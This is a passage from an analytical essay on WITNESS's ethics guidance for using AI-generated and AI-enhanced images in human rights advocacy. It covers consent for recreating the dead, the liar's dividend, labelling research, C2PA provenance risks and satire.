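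The Abuelas thanked Barros, but they called the project "not scientific but artistic-playful" and repeated that DNA testing was the only infallible method, according to The Star's *AI imagines kids of victims kidnapped during Argentina dictatorship* (2023). They said the portraits couldn't be accurate because people are more than an even mixture of their parents and because foreign apps reflect the populations of the countries they come from. Claudia Poblete, who recovered her own identity in 2000, said the software tended to produce European features. She worried about false expectations, because the faces were "imaginary and only one of the thousands of possibilities", as Hyperallergic's *Can AI Help Find the Children of Argentina's Desaparecidos?* reports. By the time of WITNESS's study, Barros had made the account private at the Abuelas' request.

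The biology supports them. Each child inherits a different half of each parent's genes, which is why siblings don't look the same. Midjourney blended photographs and had no information about which genes a child had inherited, so picking the most realistic result made the portraits more convincing but not more accurate.

WITNESS called Barros's aims laudable and knew of no reported harm, but it feared that confusion about what the children looked like could hinder the search. The greater danger is that one of the missing children will see no resemblance in their own portrait, stop wondering and never take a DNA test. Someone who takes a test because of a false resemblance will learn of the mistake. Andy Riva, a muralist who has worked with the Abuelas for twenty years, told Hyperallergic that even a poor likeness might prompt someone with doubts to inquire. Both effects are plausible, and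 the published reports don't show which is more common.

WITNESS concluded that the project had a legitimate creative purpose but that Barros fell short in carrying it out. It thought Barros, Instagram and the company behind Midjourney had all done too little to tell viewers where the images came from. It suggested a visible watermark on each portrait and said contacting relatives could have been a way to respect the wishes of the dead and missing.

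### Consent for people who can't give it

The case study is less strict about consent than the 2023 guidance. Under the Partnership on AI's framework, creators should explain how they got consent, but reasonable artistic, satirical and expressive work is exempt. In the case study, WITNESS wrote that it wanted the framework to emphasise the benefits of seeking consent when using real people's likenesses, but that this "should not be mandatory". In the 2023 guidance, anlen and Vazquez Llorente tell organisations that recreate the dead to "incorporate strict consent by the next of kin, community, or others".

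The two positions are partly compatible. The framework is for anyone who makes synthetic media. If it required consent for all art about real people, the relatives of a dead dictator could veto a film about his crimes. A human rights organisation can reasonably hold itself to a stricter standard because its work depends on the trust of victims' families.

IAbuelas falls on both sides of this division, because WITNESS describes it both as an artistic project and as an example of AI in human rights advocacy. A grandmother who comes across an invented face of her grandchild is no less hurt because an artist made it. And if the exception covers any artist, an organisation could avoid its own rule by commissioning one. The most sensible way to combine the two texts is to require strict consent whenever a rights group makes, funds or promotes the work, and to recommend it to everyone else. WITNESS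 hasn't explicitly drawn the line there, but it has since moved in that direction, saying in its 2025 submission that consent "must be foundational" for artists too.

Strict consent is also hard to apply. For the disappeared parents, a campaigner could ask the next of kin, or the Abuelas on behalf of the community, but an organisation can't give approval for every family. Consent is harder still for the missing children, because many are probably alive and some may not want a public search for their faces. A grandmother has a strong claim to be asked, but she can't really consent for a middle-aged grandchild.

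WITNESS's example of a better approach is a Mexican video about Javier Valdez, a journalist murdered in Culiacán in 2017. Propuesta Cívica, a human rights group, worked with the advertising agency Publicis Mexico to produce a deepfake in which he demands justice from the president. D&AD's *How one advertising agency spoke truth with a deepfake* (2021) describes how they made it. Diego Wallach of Publicis took a quick prototype to the director of Propuesta Cívica, who passed it on to Valdez's widow, the journalist Griselda Triana. She agreed within two days and wrote the first script. When she said the voice was wrong, the team rebuilt it by blending recordings of three actors from his region. The agency also assessed the danger to its Mexican office and left out the names of possible criminals.

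WITNESS mentions the video only as a case where the makers approached relatives, but it also does well on the guidance's other tests. Triana controlled the words and had a veto. According to the headline of CNN en Español's interview with her, *Griselda Triana*, Valdez would have used every means to demand justice for murdered journalists. This suggests what he would have wanted, which matters more than the family's convenience. The video also partly discloses that it is a recreation, since the figure says he isn't afraid because "they can't kill me twice". However, the makers built the prototype before they had permission, so Triana may have had to look at a recreation of her husband to decide whether she wanted one. Wallach says that the campaign helped to move the murder case forward and that some of the killers later received long sentences. But this is the agency's account of its own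 prize-winning work, and it doesn't show that the video led to these outcomes.

Valdez never said the words in the video. WITNESS doesn't let AI alter a survivor's tone unsupervised, yet it allows a lifelike figure of a dead person to deliver a speech that someone else wrote if the family consents. This is defensible if viewers understand that they are hearing the family. It is more troubling when the speech can affect someone's liberty. In 2025, an AI likeness of Christopher Pelkey spoke at the Arizona sentencing of the man who shot him dead, and said that the two could have been friends in another life. CCStartup, citing NPR, reports that the judge said "I loved that AI" and imposed the maximum sentence. This doesn't show whether the video influenced him, but the defendant had no way to question the likeness.

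Using a dead person's real words can still cause problems. The makers of "American Murder: Gabby Petito", a 2025 Netflix series about a young woman killed by her fiancé, had an AI version of her voice read from her diaries. Her family was involved and the series disclosed the technique, but Starling Lab notes that some viewers were uncomfortable hearing private entries read aloud.

The Archival Producers Alliance asks for less than WITNESS in such cases. It tells filmmakers to consider getting consent "when appropriate and relevant", and to take extra care when the person can't give it. The Petito series would probably satisfy both standards on consent. But the guidance also asks makers to respect the memory of the dead, and a family's permission doesn't settle whether Petito would have wanted strangers to hear her diary in her own voice.

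## Can advocates' own use of AI discredit real evidence, and does disclosure prevent it?

Consent protects the people in an image and their families, but it doesn't protect the credibility of other documenters, which WITNESS asks advocates not to undermine. The argument for that duty has three premises: synthetic media makes real footage easier to deny, well-known organisations set standards for everyone else, and small local groups suffer most when trust falls. If all three hold, an AI image can do harm even when its makers meant well and everyone in it consented.

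### Does it work to call real footage fake?

In 2023, anlen and Vazquez Llorente expected that governments and companies would find it increasingly easy to dismiss damaging footage. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron had already called this advantage for the accused the "liar's dividend."

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested for the effect in five experiments with 15,287 American adults. Participants read about an embarrassing remark that a real politician had made, though in two of the experiments some watched it on video instead. Some then saw an invented reply in which the politician called the story misinformation. One version of the reply played on general uncertainty about what is true, and another blamed political opponents. For the two experiments that used video, the table shows how much each reply raised support for the politician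 compared with silence, in standard deviations.

| Reply | Text, Feb. 2021 | Text, Nov. 2022 | Video, Feb. 2021 | Video, Nov. 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General uncertainty | 0.19 | 0.24 | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Blaming opponents | 0.15 | 0.21 | No significant effect | 0.14 |

Calling real evidence fake worked against written reports but mostly failed against video. That is good news for WITNESS, which relies on video, but the finding is four years old and video generators have improved enormously since. Schiff and colleagues suggest that growing awareness of deepfakes may explain the one case where the tactic worked against video, since the share of participants who had never heard of them fell from 22% to 8% between the two experiments.

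A later experiment, reported in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026), found a larger effect for video. In early 2024, the researchers showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring a speech. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either apologised or called the clip a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 after the deepfake claim, and 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology. People who read the deepfake claim were also more inclined to think the clip had been manipulated.

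This evidence is weaker than it looks. Nobody in the experiment saw the clip without a reply, and an apology confirms that the clip is real and may lower ratings by itself. Grohmann and colleagues calculate that doubts about the clip account for only 0.20 points of the politicians' 1.22-point advantage.

Outside the laboratory, a denial can fail almost completely. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said that an authentic leaked recording of him was AI-generated. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, classified 105 of the most-liked replies and found that 91.4% distrusted his statement and 1.9% believed it. Many argued that AI couldn't imitate several people talking over one another and sharing inside jokes. They were probably right in 2023, but that argument is no longer reliable. Others thought Ardol was a liar. Mohamed concludes that people judged such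 material more by their politics than by skill at detecting AI.

According to *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), a denial can also have procedural value at the International Criminal Court even if it never persuades the judges. A commander might answer a video of an unlawful order by saying that someone cloned the voice. A group relying on the video might then have to spend time and money finding the original file, tracing the person who filmed it and paying an expert.

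The war that began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran in February 2026 produced many such disputes. In *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War*, anlen and Alimardani (2026) describe one involving Erfan Kouchari, who photographed victims of a strike in Tehran for a state-affiliated outlet. Someone on X posted coloured "heatmaps" as proof that AI had made his pictures. Two experts thought the heatmaps looked wrong, and one believed AI had generated them. The accusation spread even though a second photographer had recorded the same scene seconds later from another position.

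People outside government also dismiss real evidence as AI-generated. After an American strike on a school in Minab, some Iranian opposition accounts abroad dismissed a photograph of the children's graves as AI, but verification later showed that it was genuine. In *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, Alimardani and Rigot (2026) observe that the burden of proof then fell on the victims. Alimardani works on technology threats at WITNESS.

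### Do large organisations set the norm, and do small ones pay?

The second premise is harder to test. The University of East Anglia collected 171 AI-generated images from 17 organisations, including Amnesty, Plan International and the World Health Organization, for its report *Artificial Authenticity*. The collection shows that large organisations use such images, but not whether smaller ones copy them. Tight budgets would push small charities towards cheap pictures even without an example to follow. Amnesty withdrew its Colombia images in 2023, but not all charities followed its lead. In October 2025 the Guardian found that charities were increasingly using AI images of extreme poverty and of survivors of sexual violence, according to Civil Society's *Rise in AI 'poverty porn' hurting charity sector, research warns*.

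WITNESS relies on its consultations for the third premise. Most of the experimental evidence concerns harm to whoever publishes the AI image. Baek, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Effect of disclosing AI-generated content on prosocial advertising evaluation*, showed 180 Americans an appeal for the conservation charity WWF with an AI-made picture. Half saw a note that AI had generated the picture, and the rest saw a false credit to a professional wildlife photographer. The first group offered to donate an average of $1.20 of a possible $2 bonus, compared with $1.61 in the second. Some of that gap may be goodwill towards the photographer. But an earlier experiment with 226 people compared the AI note with no note, and the AI note still lowered the advertisement's credibility from 4.19 to 3.56 on a seven-point scale.

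Harm to honest publishers is closer to what WITNESS fears. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, gave 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a real protest photograph or a closely matched AI image. Of those who saw the real photograph without a credit, 47.2% said it was made by AI. People who thought the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to sign up for the publisher's newsletter, even when the picture was real. The 47.2% figure overstates the confusion, since participants had to answer yes or no and many probably guessed. The difference in sign-ups may partly reflect the kind of person who suspects AI, because the researchers could not assign suspicion at random. Still, a group that publishes only real photographs can apparently lose supporters because people suspect it of using AI.

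None of these experiments tested whether one group's AI image makes people doubt another group's real footage. Schiff and colleagues found that false claims of misinformation didn't lower general trust in the media compared with silence. This is slight evidence against such a spillover, though their participants saw only one or two of these claims.

Iran International, a broadcaster opposed to the Iranian government, shared an AI-generated video that supposedly showed political prisoners on their way to a military base to serve as human shields. *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic* (Alimardani, 2026) recounts that Iran's judiciary exposed the fabrication and used it to dismiss documentation of the prisons in general. This is the harm WITNESS describes, and it fell on people who had real evidence. But the video passed for real footage. A clearly labelled drawing of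 a prison would have been much harder for the judiciary to use this way, so the case supports a ban on deception more strongly than a ban on AI illustration.

### The photographs of eight Iranian women

On 21 April 2026 President Trump posted a collage of eight women's faces and asked Iran's leaders to release the women. He included a screenshot from a pro-Israel activist who claimed Iran was preparing to hang them. The White House repeated the message, and the State Department translated it into Persian. By the end of the day Iran's judiciary had called the post "fake news". It said some of the women were free and the others faced prison at most.

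Alimardani compared both stories with the records of human rights groups. All eight names belonged to women who had been under arrest or missing since the protests of January 2026. Only Bita Hemmati had a confirmed death sentence. Mahboubeh Shabani faced a capital charge for carrying wounded protesters on her motorcycle, but there was no verdict yet. Security forces had seized two of the others at the ages of 15 and 16. Two more were out on bail, one had disappeared, and there had been no news of the last since her arrest. Trump's claim was therefore wrong about most of the women, and the judiciary's answer was wrong about at least Hemmati.

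The photographs were real, but someone had given them stylised black backgrounds and smooth, filtered skin. Alimardani infers from their appearance that the retoucher probably used AI.

The false claim and the retouching did different kinds of damage. In its statement, as Alimardani quotes it, the judiciary disputed the executions and didn't mention the photographs. It could have issued the same denial if Trump had posted ordinary snapshots. The false claim also let Trump announce the next day that Iran had cancelled the executions at his request, and it obscured Hemmati's real sentence among seven unverified ones.

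The retouching cast doubt on the women. Alimardani writes that one girl's family was waiting for a verdict while people argued over whether AI had made her photograph. Iran's embassy in South Africa then posted AI-generated images of eight women, joked that they too were about to die, and thanked ChatGPT. The joke depended on the real portraits already looking artificial. An accurate caption would have given the judiciary no false claim to refute, but the faces would still have looked suspicious.

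The false claim seems to have done more harm than the retouching, so an advocate who can fix only one thing should fix the caption. But the retouching was easier to avoid, and it's hard to see what the women gained from it.

### Does the guidance cover AI enhancement?

AI enhancement means sharpening, retouching or enlarging a real photograph or video with AI. It keeps a link to a real person or event, which a wholly generated image lacks, but the software may invent details. Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick (2026), in *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war*, give three examples. An enhanced picture of an American pilot who had parachuted into Kuwait matched a genuine blurry photograph, except that he appeared to have four fingers on each hand. Another enhanced image made a fire near Erbil airport in Iraq look much larger than it was. After federal immigration agents shot Alex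 Pretti in Minneapolis in January 2026, an enhanced video frame led some people to mistake the phone in his hand for a weapon.

WITNESS's 2023 guidance distinguishes altering a face from generating a whole event. It had in mind techniques such as face replacement, where a filmmaker changes a face to hide it and tells viewers so. The distinction works less well for enhanced evidence, because someone who enhances evidence usually wants viewers to believe they are seeing more of the truth, and a few invented pixels can change who seems to have been armed. Judged by that distinction alone, the women's portraits and the Pretti frame both look acceptable.

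The guidance's general duties still apply, but none of its sixteen questions deals specifically with details that software adds to a real photograph. A reasonable extension would be to publish the original next to the enhanced version and never enhance a disputed detail.

Publishing the original won't satisfy everyone. Kouchari posted his unedited photographs beside the processed ones, and wrote that even this wouldn't convince his accusers. But it did let others check that the people in both versions were the same and in the same positions. Ordinary photo software now includes AI retouching, as Alimardani points out, so a label that reads only "AI used" could soon apply to a large share of honest photographs. A useful label would distinguish retouching, such as brightening a street, from inventing content, such as a face.

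### What labels can and can't do

Direct disclosure, such as a caption, and indirect disclosure, such as metadata, can both fail. In its study of the portraits of Argentina's stolen children, WITNESS therefore recommended a "toolbox" of several methods. For example, Instagram could have put a visible label on each portrait and added a digital fingerprint so that people could still identify a copy after it left the platform.

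Research on ordinary labels is mixed. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people to judge news posts that combined true or false claims with real or AI-generated images. Labels on the AI images made people less likely to believe false claims, as lawmakers hope. They also made people less likely to believe true claims, which could affect an honest advocate who uses labelled AI images to illustrate real testimony. Participants also became more willing to believe false claims paired with real images, apparently because they took the missing label as reassurance.

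*Perceived Legitimacy Matters* (Li and Lu, 2026) gives some support to WITNESS's advice that a label should explain why the maker used AI. In tests on 1,171 people, AI news images lowered trust in the news organisation compared with real photographs, whatever the disclosure. But people reacted better when the organisation said it was protecting victims' privacy than when it cited costs or gave a bare disclaimer. A good reason therefore reduces the damage, provided it is true. A charity can't honestly cite privacy if it used AI only to save money.

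Labeling didn't prevent criticism of the campaigns in *Artificial Authenticity* either. About 85% of the images had appropriate captions, but of more than 400 public comments, 141 were about the ethics and authenticity of AI, 122 about the quality of the pictures, and only 80 about the cause. People who comment online aren't typical donors, but a campaign has at least partly failed if its audience discusses the AI more than the cause.

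This gives organisations a motive to keep quiet about using AI. In *AI helps until you say it does*, Niu, Wang and colleagues report an experiment in which appeal letters written or edited with AI increased donations, but not when donors knew AI had been used. WITNESS's rule that advocates should always disclose will therefore sometimes cost them money. They should accept that loss, because the alternative is to raise money by deceiving people and risk a scandal that also harms other groups.

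Disclosure also doesn't stop someone from using an image in bad faith. The Iranian embassy marked its mocking pictures with the platform's own AI label, but the pictures could make the real women's cases look absurd even to people who knew they weren't photographs.

WITNESS cites the soft edge around the disguised faces in "Welcome to Chechnya" as a creative form of visible disclosure. Unlike a caption, it can't be cropped out without cutting into the face. But a viewer who finds a clip online without any explanation may mistake the soft edge for poor compression, so the film still needs its opening title card.

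### Provenance data and the maker's safety

The main technical standard for indirect disclosure is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include Microsoft, Adobe, Google and the BBC. Software that follows it attaches a cryptographically signed record to a file, which can include the tool used, the author and the editing history. The signature makes tampering with the record detectable but doesn't prevent the record's removal. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that taking a screenshot removes it, and that platforms that don't support the standard may do so too. Castellanos and Santos concede that provenance helps only when it is present and preserved, and that most content has none.

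The opposite danger is that the provenance record survives and identifies its maker. In its 2023 guidance, WITNESS already asked whether provenance metadata could put someone at risk. WITNESS chose to take part early in the development of the C2PA standard, according to its *Human Rights In Standards* (2025), and has since examined the problem at length. Its *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* sets out seven scenarios in which governments or others turn the system against its users.

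Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* describes a filmmaker whose files could identify her without any hacking. She installs editing software that her distributors require and enters her name, email address and country. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file she exports. She could turn this off in an advanced settings panel, but she has never opened it.

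WITNESS proposes separating the record of how a file was made from the record of who made it. At a meeting described in WITNESS's *Reclaiming trust together* (2026), Alimardani said that "authenticity infrastructure cannot become surveillance infrastructure". Cryptography can help. In *Privacy for C2PA signers*, Paquin (2026) considers a photographer who wants to show that a picture comes from a known news agency without revealing which of its photographers took it. Ideally, the agency couldn't find out either, so no court could force it to identify the photographer.

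This works best for people with a well-known agency behind them. A three-person group in a provincial town has no such name to sign with, and strangers have little reason to trust an anonymous signature. If newsrooms and courts come to expect credentials, the group may also have to explain why its footage has none. That is why Castellanos and Santos's condition, that new safeguards must not add to the burden of proof on the weakest, is as important as the encryption.

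### Satire

anlen and Vazquez Llorente want satire protected under international standards on free expression, a subject that WITNESS and MIT's Co-Creation Studio took up in their report *Just Joking!* The exception that WITNESS makes to consent for political satire covers only the public figure. If a satirist puts a politician's face on a private person's body, or places the politician among recognisable bystanders, the guidance still asks whether those people agreed.

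Satire needs especially clear labelling in place of consent, because people can strip a joke of its context and pass it off as fact. If genuine satirists label their work from the start, it is also harder for someone who publishes a malicious fake to call it a joke later.

In March 2024, a member of the public in Sudan used AI to make a recording in which the paramilitary leader known as Hemedti appeared to conspire with civilian politicians. Mohamed says that people in Sudan made such recordings either as sarcasm or to raise awareness. This one had been declared AI-generated, but that context was lost when others shared it as authentic, and national television helped to spread it. One question in the guidance is how easily someone could edit out a watermark. Cutting a spoken notice from the start of a sound recording takes a few seconds. A satirist would do better to make the voice say something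 impossible every half-minute, so that any usable excerpt is recognizable as satire.

WITNESS also asks whether viewers can trace a satirical clip back to its creator, and whether that could put someone at risk. Both may be true for a person who mocks a violent ruler. They can leave their name out of the metadata while keeping the record that AI made the clip, but a supporter who receives it as a screen recording won't see that record.
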